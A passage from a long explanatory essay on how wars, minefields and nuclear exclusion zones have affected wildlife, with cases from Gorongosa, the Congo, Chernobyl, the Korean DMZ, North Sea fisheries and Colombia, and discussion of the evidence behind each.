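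These results depend on hunters' memories of animals they had hunted up to forty years before. Hunters in their thirties had no first-hand knowledge of 1974, and older men who remember the herds of their youth fondly may exaggerate them. The researchers found hunters by asking one to recommend the next, so friends with similar opinions could be over-represented. They also dropped three interviews whose answers clearly differed from the rest, which made the hunters seem more unanimous than they were. Hunters living in a park without permission also have some reason to blame soldiers' rifles rather than their own choices. Surveys from the early 1970s confirm that elephants, buffalo, eland and roan antelope were widespread before the war, so the general picture is probably right even if the individual scores are rough.

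### Ivory in the Congo

Biologists surveyed forest elephants before and after the war in the Okapi Faunal Reserve, a forest in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The elephants are hard to see, so the biologists counted dung along the same 280 kilometres of transects in about 1995 and again in about 2006. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (Beyers, Hart and colleagues, 2011) reports that dung density fell by 48%. It estimates that the number of elephants fell from 6,439 to 3,288, but warns that the absolute numbers depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast dung rots and how much an elephant produces.

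Poaching had almost stopped in the reserve after the international ban on ivory trading in 1989. In 1996 armed groups moved in, looted the park headquarters, disarmed the guards and brought in hunters. In 2002 investigators estimated that about six and a half tonnes of ivory had left the reserve and its surroundings within a year. The soldiers ate elephant meat and sold the tusks.

The elephants that survived lived mostly in the centre of the reserve, near the headquarters at Epulu, where rangers still gave some protection. Distance from towns, roads, clearings and guards explained 17% of the variation in where elephants lived before the war and 70% afterwards. Elephants did even worse in other parts of eastern Congo, where no one protected them. This is better evidence that guards mattered than the Angolan hunters can give, because dung shows where the animals were living, not just what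 people believe about them. It isn't conclusive, since Epulu could also have been safer for other reasons, such as being harder for the militias to reach.

Researchers in Garamba, a Congolese park, found that wartime brought more hunting for meat even though anti-poaching patrols continued throughout, according to Gaynor and colleagues. Daskin and Pringle, however, write that anti-poaching efforts there broke down during the conflicts of the 1990s, ending the last wild population of northern white rhinos. Perhaps patrols continued in some form but could no longer protect an animal with such a valuable horn. Wars seldom wipe out a whole kind of animal, but when Daskin and Pringle wrote, only two northern white rhinos were still alive, both female and both in captivity in Kenya.

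### Collapse and recovery in Gorongosa

The best measurements of a wartime crash in wildlife numbers come from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, because an ecologist had counted its animals from the air shortly before the civil war. The war lasted from 1977 to 1992, and much of it took place in and around the park. *War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compares 15 aerial counts of the same stretch of valley floor, three from before the war and twelve from 1994 to 2018.

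Before the war, the nine main species of large plant-eaters together weighed about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometre. By the mid-1990s this had fallen by 96%. People hunted the animals for food and for sale, and ivory helped pay for the fighting. The carcasses observers saw in 1994 were already old, so most of the buffalo, elephants and hippos had probably died before 1990.

Buffalo, once the most numerous of the nine, did not appear in a count until 2001, and wildebeest not until 2007. Pilots saw a few of each on other flights, so both had survived in tiny numbers. The first post-war counts covered only a small part of the valley, about 4% in 1994, and could easily have missed a herd. The exact percentages are so uncertain for that reason, but sampling error can't explain such large losses across so many species.

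By 2010 the total weight of the nine species had recovered to more than half its pre-war level, and by 2018 to about 95%. (Princeton University gave a figure of 80% in January 2018, before that year's count.) Most of this was natural growth after a restoration project brought back protection, as wardens released only 465 animals from elsewhere.

By 2018, the total weight of the park's animals had almost returned to its prewar level, but the mix of species had changed. Elephants, hippos and buffalo made up 89% of the weight before the war and 23% in 2018. Waterbuck, a medium-to-large antelope, had multiplied to more than 55,000 and made up 74%.

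Predators did worse than their prey. Gorongosa had about 200 lions before the war and a handful after it, and its leopards, hyenas and wild dogs all but disappeared, according to *The Primates of Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique*. Few people hunt lions for food. The lions starved when their prey went, or died in snares that hunters had set for antelope. Predators are also scarce to begin with, since 1,000 kilograms of prey supports only about 15 kilograms of predators. Wardens reintroduced wild dogs, leopards, hyenas and jackals from 2018 onwards, according to Hutchinson, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *Ecology of community reassembly*. Baboons seem to have survived the war almost unharmed. Genetic analyses found no sign that their numbers had shrunk much, according to *Bipedality in chacma baboons (Papio ursinus griseipes) in Gorongosa National Park*.

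### Poisoned forests and a broken dam

Armies also destroy habitat on purpose. Between 1962 and 1971 American aircraft sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide over South Vietnam, much of it Agent Orange, to remove the leaves that hid guerrillas and to kill crops. Mangroves suffered most, because a single spraying often killed them, and about a third of the country's mangrove forest died. Two American zoologists, Gordon Orians and E. W. Pfeiffer, toured the area in 1969 and saw almost no insect-eating or fruit-eating birds in the dead mangroves. Inland forests usually survived one spraying, but grass and bamboo took over many places after repeated spraying.

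Nobody wanted the land under those forests. War adds a kind of gain that hardly exists in peacetime, since an army may benefit from destroying a habitat it has no use for if its enemy is using it. Iraqi forces did something similar when they set fire to hundreds of oil wells during the Gulf War of 1991. The pollution killed seabirds and fish hundreds of kilometres down the Persian Gulf. The harm to those animals was a by-product, whereas the birds of the Vietnamese mangroves lost a habitat that was deliberately destroyed.

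Even in Vietnam and Cambodia, hunters wiped out animals that had survived the herbicide. Javan rhinos lived through the spraying and the bombing, but in 2010, thirty-five years after the war ended, rangers found the last one in Vietnam dead with a bullet in its leg and its horn missing. In eastern Cambodia, people hunted so heavily for meat and international trade during decades of conflict that elephants, Siamese crocodiles and two species of deer disappeared from the area.

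During the war in Ukraine, the largest between two industrial states in decades, the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river gave way on 6 June 2023 while Russian troops held it. Ukraine accuses Russia of blowing it up, which Russia denies. A reservoir of more than 2,000 square kilometres drained away, leaving fish to die on the mud, and the flood drowned animals on the islands and low ground downstream. Oleksandra Shumilova and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that the bare reservoir bed was the greater long-term danger. They estimated that its sediment held about 83,000 tonnes of toxic heavy metals, which later floods could carry into the river and the Black Sea.

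Willows and poplars have meanwhile spread across the same bed, which Soviet engineers flooded in the 1950s. In a sense this is the reverse of Balbina, where a dam flooded a forest, and the new forest may last if no one rebuilds the dam. It is too early to say whether wildlife will lose or gain in the end, and the answer will probably differ for river fish, reservoir fish and birds.

Most harm from the fighting in Ukraine is harder to see than a flood. In 2024 Charlie Russell and colleagues reported on 19 satellite-tagged greater spotted eagles that migrated across the country in the spring of 2022. Although no one was aiming at the birds, they flew about 85 kilometres further than in earlier years and stopped less often to rest and feed. A longer flight may leave an eagle weaker for breeding, but Russell's team could not tell how many chicks, if any, were lost because of the war.

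### Animals that feed on the dead

A few species benefit from war. In Vietnam, Orians and Pfeiffer heard that tigers had learned to associate gunfire with dead and wounded people. The best modern evidence comes from Tigray in northern Ethiopia, where a war from November 2020 to November 2022 killed several hundred thousand people. Spotted hyenas there had long lived peacefully beside people, feeding mostly on waste from the towns. The fighting and the siege left people starving, and nobody collected the rubbish.

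Yirga, Freckleton and Beckerman (2025), in *War‐Induced Behavioral Change in Spotted Hyena (Crocuta crocuta) Populations in Tigray*, compared six sites of heavy fighting with six similar sites nearby without it. They played recorded hyena calls at night and counted the hyenas that came, which totaled 220 at the battle sites and 98 at the others. Human hair was found in 6% of hyena droppings from the battle sites and in none from the others. Villagers said soldiers had forbidden them to bury their dead, and they reported no hyena attacks on living people.

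Households at the battle sites also reported losing 46 head of livestock to hyenas, leopards and wolves in the two years before the war and 599 during it. At the other sites the number rose from 105 to 330, so some of the increase must come from general hunger and disorder rather than nearby battles.

The hyenas at the battle sites may have gathered from elsewhere rather than multiplied. Yirga and colleagues counted them a year or more after the war and had no earlier counts from the same places. Hyenas live in clans, and one calling station drew 50 animals, so a few large clans could account for much of the difference. Either way, a war that leaves hyenas well fed and herders poorer could end a long period of tolerance between them.

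### Why hunger did more harm than fire

Hungry people with rifles seek out animals, whereas bombs kill whichever ones are nearby. Large herbivores are "walking stores of meat" to people short of food, Daskin told the Princeton Alumni Weekly. This is why large animals suffered most in Angola and Gorongosa, though they are not especially vulnerable to explosions. Burned or poisoned forest can begin to regrow within years, but elephants breed slowly, and predators may need people to reintroduce them.

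Elephants in the Okapi reserve were safe in the early 1990s because poachers faced guards and had few buyers for ivory. There's no sign that people had grown fonder of elephants. War removed the guards, spread rifles and made meat scarce. Killing animals became easier and more rewarding, so they died even if nobody's feelings about them had changed.

Firepower poorly explains wildlife losses in two cases. Hunters in Quiçama killed more animals during ceasefires than during the fighting, because they no longer feared running into guerrillas. In the Okapi reserve, Congolese soldiers helped the park authority regain control, after which it recorded no elephant poaching in 2006. Three years later, soldiers from the same army led a new surge in poaching, with 36 elephants reported killed.

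## Wildlife in the Chernobyl exclusion zone

On 26 April 1986, reactor four at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire. Radioactive material fell on much of Europe, most heavily on northern Ukraine and southern Belarus. The authorities moved out everyone living within about 30 kilometres of the plant and have let almost none of them return. In Angola and Mozambique, wildlife suffered mainly because armed and hungry people hunted it. Because people left the Chernobyl area while the contamination remained, biologists can ask whether the absence of people or the radiation affected the animals more.

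### How large the zone is

Published figures for the size of the exclusion zone and the number of people evacuated differ. *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl* (Deryabina, Kuchmel and colleagues, 2015) gives 4,200 square kilometres and 116,000 evacuees. *Signatures of Radiation-Induced Stress and Putative Selection on Immune Targets* (Love, Lance and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,762 square kilometres and more than 200,000 evacuees. Both areas include land in Belarus. The larger area matches the sum of the Ukrainian zone, about 2,600 square kilometres, and the Belarusian reserve, 2,162. The smaller one probably follows an older boundary.

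The two counts of people seem to cover different periods. The lower one covers the 1986 evacuation, but resettlement from contaminated land continued for years. People lived in the Ukrainian village of Poliske, for example, until 1990. The higher count probably includes some of these later departures.

The zone has never been completely empty of people. About 1,000 live on the Ukrainian side, mostly guards, scientists and service staff in the town of Chornobyl (the Ukrainian spelling), according to *Shining a light on elusive lynx* (Palmero, Smith and colleagues, 2023). Tens of thousands of tourists also visited in the years before 2022. But farming and logging have largely stopped, and a biosphere reserve now covers 87% of the Ukrainian part.

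The contamination is patchy. The heaviest fallout ran north-west towards Belarus, and hotspots such as the Red Forest, just west of the reactor, lie close to much cleaner ground. An elk may cross both kinds of ground in a day, while a mouse may spend its whole life on one.

### What the census found

Several early studies of the zone reported strong effects of radiation and far fewer animals. Deryabina, who worked at the Belarusian reserve, and her colleagues tested this with long-term counts of animal tracks in the zone and in four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region. Track counts show where a species is more common, but not how many animals there are. Elk, roe deer, red deer and wild boar were about as abundant in the zone as in the reserves, and wolves were more than seven times as abundant. Because the reserves already protect their animals, the zone would probably compare even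 better with ordinary farmland.

The team also had helicopter surveys from the first ten years after the accident, which showed elk, roe deer and boar increasing. *At site of world's worst nuclear disaster, the animals have returned* (2015), a press release from the journal's publisher, attributes a dip in boar numbers to a disease outbreak unrelated to radiation. Jim Smith, one of the researchers, thought it "very likely" that there are now many more animals than before the accident. The surveys can't confirm this because they began a year after the explosion.

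An increase alone would be weak evidence, because a few mild winters could have caused it, or the animals could have been recovering from the first, most intense radiation, which undisputedly harmed wildlife. But in the same years elk and boar were declining elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, probably because poverty and weaker enforcement led to more hunting. Mild winters would have helped animals on both sides of the boundary. The zone had more radiation and fewer people than the surrounding country, and since radiation doesn't increase elk numbers, the lack of people is the more likely explanation.

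Recovery from the initial harm is harder to rule out, and it may account for part of the increase. But *Wormwood Forest* (Mycio, 2005) reports that the amount of radioactive material in the animals' bodies fell for three years, began to rise again in the fourth and peaked between 1992 and 1994. Elk and boar numbers were growing during the years when the animals carried more of it.

Wolves fared far better in the exclusion zone than predators did in wartime Gorongosa. They had plenty of deer and boar to eat and few hunters to avoid. People hunt extensively on the land around the zone, and wolves from a smaller reserve are more likely to stray onto hunted land.

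### Fewer tracks where the dose is higher

The biologists Anders Pape Møller and Timothy Mousseau, by contrast, found fewer mammals where the background radiation was higher. In early 2009, mostly over two days in February, a single observer counted tracks in fresh snow along 161 strips of roadside west of the plant, each 100 metres long.

Their measure of radiation was weak because a reading from a hand-held Geiger counter at the start of each strip shows neither what an animal has eaten nor where else it has been. Beaugelin-Seiller, Garnier-Laplace and colleagues (2020), in *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals*, tried to correct this for the 12 species in the survey. For each species they drew a circle around the strip, sized to the animal's home range, and looked up the radioactive caesium and strontium in the soil there. They then estimated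 the total dose an adult would receive from outside its body and from its food over the species' generation time, which is nearly two years for a mouse and about ten for an elk. They used the average over all 12 species as the dose for that strip.

After dropping 16 strips surveyed on other dates, they found that a tenfold higher dose went with about 59% fewer mammals (uncertainty range 47% to 68%). The difference was 66% for prey and 49% for predators. If the relationship holds over a wider range, a hundredfold higher dose would go with about 83% fewer mammals. Harm is also plausible because doses on the more contaminated strips exceeded the level above which radiation protection bodies expect some mammals to breed less well.

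The dose reconstruction improves on the Geiger counter, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Møller and Mousseau were both on the 2020 team, which used the same two days of tracks. More than 80% of the strips had fewer than four animals, and the observer could have counted one animal twice. Tracks also show where animals walk, so fewer tracks on more radioactive ground could mean that deer feed elsewhere rather than that fewer are alive. The team allowed for grass and bush cover, which might affect where animals walk, but could not fully account for human activity. Beaugelin-Seiller and colleagues call their findings "fragile" and accept that the dose reconstruction can't prove that radiation caused the shortage of animals.

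### How both findings can be true

Møller and Mousseau mainly compared more and less contaminated places in and around the zone, whereas the census compared the whole zone with other parts of the region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hunting and farming keep ordinary countryside at 20 elk per 100 square kilometres, that the same land without people would support 100, and that radiation cuts the number by 60% on the most contaminated tenth of the zone. That tenth then has 40 elk per 100 square kilometres and the rest has 100, an average of 94. Somebody comparing places inside the zone would correctly find 60% fewer elk where the dose is high, while somebody comparing the zone with the countryside would correctly find more than four times as many elk in the zone.

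This settles only part of the dispute. Deryabina and colleagues also reported no evidence that radiation reduced mammal numbers, which directly contradicts Møller and Mousseau. Car, Gilles and colleagues (2022), in *Unusual evolution of tree frog populations in the Chernobyl exclusion zone*, describe the studies of wildlife numbers there as inconclusive and often divergent, with results that depend on how the researchers sampled. The 2009 survey also compared places inside the zone with places outside it, because its 42 least contaminated strips lay just beyond the boundary.

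The match with the four reserves doesn't rule out some harm from radiation. The zone is large and has unusually few people, so without the contamination it might have held more elk and boar than the reserves, and radiation could have kept their numbers down. Researchers have no uncontaminated zone of the same size to compare it with.

The zone may also be what ecologists call a sink, a place where deaths exceed births and animals from outside make up the difference. A sink can look full of wildlife while harming it. This is unlikely for the wolves, because the sparser population outside would have to keep supplying the denser one inside. One young wolf also left the zone, travelling at least 369 kilometres from its home range there. The University of Missouri's *Wolves in Chernobyl could spread to other areas, help support other populations* (2018) argues that the zone may supply wolves to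 the rest of the region. A sink is more plausible for small animals that live on the most radioactive ground.

### Cameras in the zone and outside it

The newest comparison avoids some of the problems with using tracks. For *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge*, Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues placed cameras at 174 sites across northern Ukraine in 2020 and 2021, with 87 in the zone and 87 in smaller reserves, national parks and unprotected land. The cameras photographed people at 3 of the sites in the zone and 57 of the sites elsewhere.

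Kudrenko and colleagues recorded 13 wild mammal species in the zone, more than in any other area they surveyed. They also estimated each species' occupancy, the probability that it uses a given site, after allowing for animals the cameras missed. Lynx occupancy was 0.74 in the zone and 0.19 in the two reserves where it was lowest. Wolf occupancy hardly differed, at 0.63 in the zone and 0.57 in the national park where it was lowest. This is compatible with the sevenfold difference in the census, because occupancy is a poor measure of how many wolves there are. A pack roams so widely that a few wolves can use nearly every site in a district.

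The small parks did no better than the unprotected land beside them. A strict nature reserve bordering the zone, where officials also restrict access because of contamination, had occupancy about as high as the zone's for several species. This suggests that keeping people out helps, but the zone is also much larger than the parks. Size may explain part of the difference, as at Balbina, where only the biggest islands kept most of their animals. The timing also differed, since most of the cameras in the zone ran in 2020 and the others in 2021. In the statistical model, the effect of protection type on occupancy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

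Even so, Mousseau called it the most comprehensive survey of large wild mammals ever made in the region, according to Good Morning America (2026). His praise matters because he has long been a leading critic of the idea that the zone's wildlife is flourishing.

Some of the zone's animals were introduced deliberately. Conservationists brought in 23 Przewalski's horses, an endangered wild horse from Asia, in 1998 and 1999, and by 2021 there were about 120. Others released European bison on the Belarusian side. Lynx and brown bears, which had disappeared locally before the accident, came back on their own.

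### What radiation may be doing to the animals

A large wolf population could still include many sick animals. Love and colleagues trapped eleven wolves in the Belarusian part of the zone in 2014 and 2016, took blood from them and released them. Eight wore collars that recorded their position and the radiation around them every 35 minutes. The team compared the eleven wolves' blood with samples from nine wolves shot by hunters in northern Belarus and from 27 wolves in Yellowstone National Park in the United States.

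The zone's wolves differed from the other wolves in their mix of white blood cells and in the activity of genes involved in immunity and the response to damaged DNA. Some stretches of their DNA linked to immunity and the body's response to tumours had also diverged unusually far. This could be a sign that natural selection has favoured animals that tolerate radiation better over the seven or so wolf generations since 1986. The evidence is thin, since the study of gene activity used only nine wolves from the zone. Blood from trapped and shot wolves might also differ for reasons unrelated to radiation.

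If selection is occurring, some wolves have left fewer descendants than others because radiation harmed them. A population can remain dense despite such losses if enough of its young survive. None of the wolves the researchers handled looked malnourished or abnormal.

Results for other animals are mixed. Car and colleagues sampled 216 tree frogs from 19 populations and found an unusually high mutation rate in part of the DNA of frogs from the zone, along with signs that only small numbers were breeding. They suspect that the frogs make up for harmful mutations by laying many eggs. Elk and wolves have too few young to compensate this way. Tuech, Guillin and colleagues (2026) report in *The Chornobyl Dogs* that a genetic analysis of dogs descended from abandoned pets found no raised mutation rate.

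### Fire and occupation

The accident left few people in the zone, but it did not guarantee that people would stay away. In spring 2020, people burning stubble outside the south-western boundary started large forest fires. Pine plantations from after the Second World War and dried-out swamps help such fires spread, according to *The World After Humans*, by the Ukrainian site Texty. The cameras set up that summer recorded red deer and Przewalski's horses more often in burned forest, probably because fresh plants were growing there. Less mobile animals must have fared worse.

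Russian troops occupied the Ukrainian zone for 36 days from 24 February 2022. Researchers had already set out cameras to monitor lynx, and 31 of these recorded before, during and after the occupation. Ukrainian soldiers later had to clear mines before anyone could collect the cameras. The researchers used interviews with plant workers and others to rate each day's fighting from zero to ten, and compared the animals' activity with that of the year before.

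The University of Freiburg's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026) reports that red deer and foxes became less active at night, although the researchers had expected animals to become more nocturnal. As the fighting intensified, cameras recorded fewer roe deer and more red deer. Hares and red deer became more nocturnal in response to fires, most of which the fighting had started. The records cover a few months of behaviour, so they can't show whether any population shrank. The longer-term risk is that soldiers will remain. Marco Heurich, who led the work with Svitlana Kudrenko, sees the zone turning into a militarised landscape.

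Mines and soldiers can keep other people out, as they do in Korea. Since 2022 the war has also brought in dogs from evacuated villages and combat areas, and some are more aggressive than the dogs already in the zone.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the government evacuated the land around it. Biologists disagree about the wildlife there much as they do about Chernobyl's, according to Tuech and colleagues, so Fukushima does not settle the argument. The 2020 dose reconstruction used a method from an earlier study of birds near Fukushima. Wild boar in both places have carried radioactive caesium in their muscles, which shows that they were exposed but not whether their numbers are falling. Residents have been returning to parts of the evacuated area, so any refuge for wildlife there may not last as long as Chernobyl's.

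### People's absence against the contamination

Over several decades, the absence of people helped large mammals more than the remaining contamination harmed them. Smith said the results do not mean that radiation is good for wildlife, only that "the effects of human habitation, including hunting, farming, and forestry, are a lot worse". The evidence doesn't show that the same is true for frogs or insects, in the first months after the accident, or in the few most contaminated places. It also can't separate the effects of hunting from those of farming and logging, because all three stopped together.

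The radiation was a by-product harm, since nobody decided to poison the forest. The refuge was also accidental. People left to protect themselves, because contamination had made the land too costly to use, much as poor soil protected the invented bog. That protection weakens with time. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which account for nearly all the dose, both lose half their radioactivity in about 30 years, so roughly 40% of the original amount remains after 40 years. The legal reserves may matter more as the danger fades. (Whether radiation would keep machines out at all is a different question.)

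None of these surveys measured whether the animals live well. A count of deer doesn't show how many have tumours, and roe deer may live in more fear in a forest with seven times as many wolves. Counts of dogs have the same limitation. Several hundred descendants of abandoned pets still live around the plant and in the empty towns. Until recently they bred faster than the area could support, and many puppies died young. Since 2017 vets have sterilised almost all the established dogs, so there will be fewer dogs and probably much less suffering.

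## The Korean Demilitarized Zone and other areas closed by war

The Korean War stopped in July 1953 with an armistice, and no peace treaty has followed. Almost nobody has lived since then in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between the two armies. Mines, fences and soldiers keep civilians out, and each army stays on its own side because it fears the other. The ground isn't poisoned, unlike the ground around Chernobyl.

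### The strip and the zone beside it

Under the armistice, both sides pulled back two kilometres from the line between them. The resulting strip is four kilometres wide on paper and runs 248 kilometres from the mouth of the Imjin River to the east coast, according to Cho (2019), in *비무장지대(DMZ)의 생태적 가치와 국제자연보호지역*. These dimensions give an area of 992 square kilometres. Won, in *Wildlife and Habitat Conservation of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ)*, gives 907, about half in each country, probably because both armies have moved their fences inward in places.

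Nobody knows how many mines the strip contains. *Application of a Drone Magnetometer System to Military Mine Detection* cites an unofficial figure of a million, about 1,100 per square kilometre, and calls the DMZ and its surroundings the most densely mined land in the world.

A second restricted area, the civilian control zone, lies south of the strip, and outsiders need the army's permission to enter it. It extends an average of eight kilometres from the border. As many as 20,000 people live there, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *South Korea to shift civilian restricted line at border with North Korea*, and others come in to farm. Many of the places known as "DMZ nature" are in this second zone, not the DMZ itself. South Korean officials criticise this confusion in *Ecological Characteristics*, on their website dmz.go.kr.

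### A refuge that neither army intended

The armistice was meant to stop the shooting and does not protect animals. South Korean law would make the DMZ a nature reserve only after unification, and then only for two years. In 2011 South Korea applied to have its half of the DMZ and the land behind it recognised as a UNESCO biosphere reserve. It applied alone because North Korea showed no interest, and the application failed. Later applications on both sides of the border left the DMZ out.

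By the rule of gain, cost and weight, the strip would stay wild even if both governments gave the animals no weight. The flat parts were farmland before the war, so the land has value, but a government that sent in farmers and tractors would risk a fight with a heavily armed neighbour. The invented bog survived because its soil was poor, whereas the Korean strip survives because enemy guns make it dangerous to farm. That threat can vanish within months if the two sides make peace or one collapses, while poor soil improves only slowly.

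The protection also depends on both sides being strong enough to hurt each other and unwilling to attack first. During the war, battles for the hilltops left the strip in ruins, and plants and animals returned only after the fighting stopped.

### What the surveys count

Cho gives the two main lists of vertebrates that South Korean agencies have published for the "DMZ area", which means the strip, the control zone and parts of the west coast.

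| Group | 2007 list | 2016 list |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 51 | 43 |
| Birds | 263 | 266 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 28 | 34 |
| Fish | 156 | 136 |
| Total | 498 | 479 |

Surveyors draw the area's boundary differently, and the first list drew on older publications, so the drop from 51 mammal species to 43 doesn't mean that eight died out. Hardly any of the data come from inside the strip, where biologists have had to keep to army patrol paths for short periods and could take few measurements. Otherwise they have relied on satellite images, telescopes on observation posts, and the assumption that unfarmed parts of the control zone resemble the strip. The private DMZ Ecology Research Institute, which counts birds, can work only on the periphery, according to Michigan Public (2019).

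Since 2014 the National Institute of Ecology has surveyed the strip with the army. Its automatic cameras took the first pictures of Asiatic black bears and musk deer there, according to OhmyNews' *DMZ를 세계 참전국과 남북전사자들의 국립묘지, 추모지대로 보존하자* (2026). Poachers have made musk deer rare by killing them for their musk. The institute's *Animals Living in the DMZ* shows a long-tailed goral, an endangered wild goat, that another camera photographed in a mined area.

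Even the control zone is hard to survey. *Proposal of a Non-Invasive Research Approach* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trail in Hwacheon where surveyors found 16 mammal species in 2022, when they had access in two or three seasons. They found 13 in 2024, when tension with the North limited them to spring. As an experiment, the team collected six spider webs along the trail and analysed the DNA stuck to them. Near droppings that field surveyors had attributed to the leopard cat, an endangered species, the webs held DNA from house cats. Surveyors usually identify leopard cats by droppings and footprints, so they may have made the same mistake elsewhere, though a single case is weak evidence.

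Kim and colleagues also report that the strip and control zone cover 1.13% of South Korea's land and hold about 4,315 species, or 16.5% of all those known in the country. Figures of this kind are often cited, but this one doesn't show that the border is richer in species than other countryside, because small areas hold a disproportionate share of species. Under the species–area relation, an ordinary 1.13% of a country should hold about 33% of its species if the exponent is 0.25, and 21% if it is 0.35. The true share near the border must be higher than 16.5%, because much of the ground remains unsearched.

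The count of threatened species is better evidence. According to a National Institute of Ecology exhibition, which gives a higher total of 6,168 species, the DMZ area has 102 of South Korea's 267 endangered species, or 38%. Endangered species tend to have few places left to live, so finding this many in one small area means more than finding many common species would.

### Cranes in the rice fields

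The border's most celebrated animals are its cranes. About 1,500 of the world's roughly 3,800 red-crowned cranes spend the winter at Cheorwon, in the middle of the peninsula. About 10,000 white-naped cranes join them, according to the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo (2026). Last winter's count of more than 11,000 cranes was the highest ever, according to 서's *철원 DMZ두루미평화타운·철새도래지… 지질‧생태명소 선정*.

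Many of these cranes sleep on a reservoir built in 1976 to water the rice fields, and they feed on grain left after the harvest. Some farmers leave water and straw out for them. Cranes need people to grow rice in summer and leave them alone in winter, and the control zone provides both because it has farmers but few visitors.

A record count in Cheorwon may also reflect worse conditions elsewhere. Dong-A Ilbo reports that some of the cranes came south because food was short in North Korea, and that people call them "defector cranes". If cranes are crowding into Cheorwon because other wintering grounds have deteriorated, the count could rise without any gain for the species as a whole.

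In Yeoncheon, further west, cranes feed on a grain called Job's tears. Farmers plant less of it each year because sesame and ginseng earn them more. Lee Su-dong, who has studied the border's cranes for more than ten years, points out that the government protects the places where they sleep but has no policy for the fields where they eat.

### Fires, fences and missing predators

Cho, who worked inside the strip in 2001, found that soldiers burn vegetation to keep a clear view and that fires are frequent. Apart from some high mountains in the east, the forest is young and simple, mostly oak, and grass and reeds cover the old paddies. Cho found only nine trees in one plot of 125 square metres. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, write that natural forests in the two zones have been free of human disturbance for over 70 years.

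His account is more convincing, since he measured the trees and later teams found much the same in other parts of the strip. But he still thinks the strip has value, because the fires produce plenty of young growth for deer and other plant-eaters, which have no large predators to fear, and keep open a mix of grassland and thin woodland that is rare elsewhere. He expects the original forest would return within about a century if the fires stopped.

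Tigers, leopards, wolves and lynx have probably disappeared from the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Lynx and bears returned to the Chernobyl zone by themselves, but the Korean strip is much smaller. A single male Siberian tiger can use a territory about as large as the whole strip. Fences also make it hard for animals to get in. A triple fence blocks the southern edge, and North Korea is putting up wire on its side where there was none, according to OhmyNews. The fences that keep hunters out may also keep musk deer from finding mates. Mines can kill animals heavy enough to set them off, though how often this happens is unclear.

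There is farmland inside the DMZ on the northern side, but by Won's figures it covers only 2.8% of the whole zone, so farming has done less damage so far than it could.

### The line moves north

In June 2026 the South Korean defence ministry announced that it would move the edge of the civilian control zone closer to the border, from an average of eight kilometres away to six. This would loosen the rules on about 270 square kilometres in stages from 2027, according to *Defense ministry to redraw Civilian Control Line near inter-Korean border* (Bahk, 2026). The ministry also plans to lift restrictions on another 450 square kilometres of less tightly controlled land. Together the two areas are four-fifths the size of the DMZ.

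The ministry explained that it has fewer conscripts and better weapons, and residents had been asking for the change for years. The assessments an official mentioned concern military operations, surveying and the protection of bases. None of this suggests that anyone wants to harm the cranes. The army needs less land than before, and the government's news site titled its report *Narrower Civilian Control Line to help develop surrounding areas* (Kang, 2026). The Lowy Institute's *DMZ changes put birds on a trip wire* warns that the ecological damage will reach far beyond the peninsula.

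The strip stays closed for now. Cho thinks that unification without a plan could quickly return it to its prewar state, and he suggests that a united Korea might keep the mines, the fences and even the fires. The Guardian's *‘Landmines have become the greatest protectors’* (2025) also describes the mines as protectors in its title.

### Fish in the North Sea

There is no wildlife count for the Korean strip from before it closed. Fisheries allow a better before-and-after comparison because boats record what they catch. During both world wars, navies took over many North Sea trawlers, and mines and submarines kept much of the remaining fleet in port. When British steam trawlers went back to work in 1919, they landed roughly twice as much fish per day at sea as in 1913. Within a few years, the catch per day had fallen back to about its prewar level.

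The same thing happened after the Second World War, when the plaice stock had grown to about three times its pre-war weight. Doug Beare and colleagues later traced the war's effect on cod, haddock and whiting, and described waves of fish that had been able to grow old passing through the population year after year.

Hardly anyone disputes that the fish recovered because war kept fishermen away, and declined because they returned. Catches per day can mislead, since skippers go first to the best grounds, but that would not explain why they doubled across a whole fleet and fell again once fishing resumed. Fishermen cared no more about plaice in 1919 than in 1913. In 1946 governments agreed on the size of the mesh in nets but not on limits to the fleets.

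### Colombia after the guerrillas left

For decades the guerrillas of the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel army, controlled large areas of forest. In many places they restricted clearing and fined farmers who broke the rules, partly because the trees hid their camps from aircraft. Elsewhere in the country, farmers cleared a great deal of forest during the war. The FARC signed a peace deal with the government in November 2016 and left the areas it had controlled.

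Colombia's environmental institute, IDEAM, recorded the loss of about 124,000 hectares of forest in 2015, 179,000 in 2016 and 220,000 in 2017. The area lost in 2017 was more than twice the size of the Korean Demilitarized Zone. Nicola Clerici and colleagues compared deforestation in 39 protected areas in the three years before the deal and the three years after it. Deforestation increased in 31 of them, and the overall rate rose by 177%, as ranchers and land speculators moved in faster than the state did.

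Peace was probably not the only cause, as clearing had already risen sharply before the signing. By 2023 the loss had fallen to about 79,000 hectares, less than before the deal. This seems to be partly because a breakaway guerrilla faction had banned clearing in its territory, so the forest still depended on what armed groups found useful. Losses rose again in 2024.

Thurstan, Hockings and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning a resilient future for biodiversity conservation*, found this pattern in studies of other conflicts. Fighting can create refuges by keeping people away, but once it ends, the roads that soldiers built make remote land easier to settle and exploit.

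### Penguins and artillery ranges

Argentine forces laid more than 20,000 mines in the Falkland Islands in 1982, some of them on beaches where penguins come ashore. The penguins were too light to set them off. Fences kept out people and sheep, so the native grass grew back. Clearance teams removed the last known mines in November 2020.

This charming story is rather weak evidence. The islands have around a million penguins, most of them on shores that nobody ever mined, so the minefields can't have done much for the total. A minefield is also a refuge only for animals too light to set off the mines, which includes penguins but not sea lions or people.

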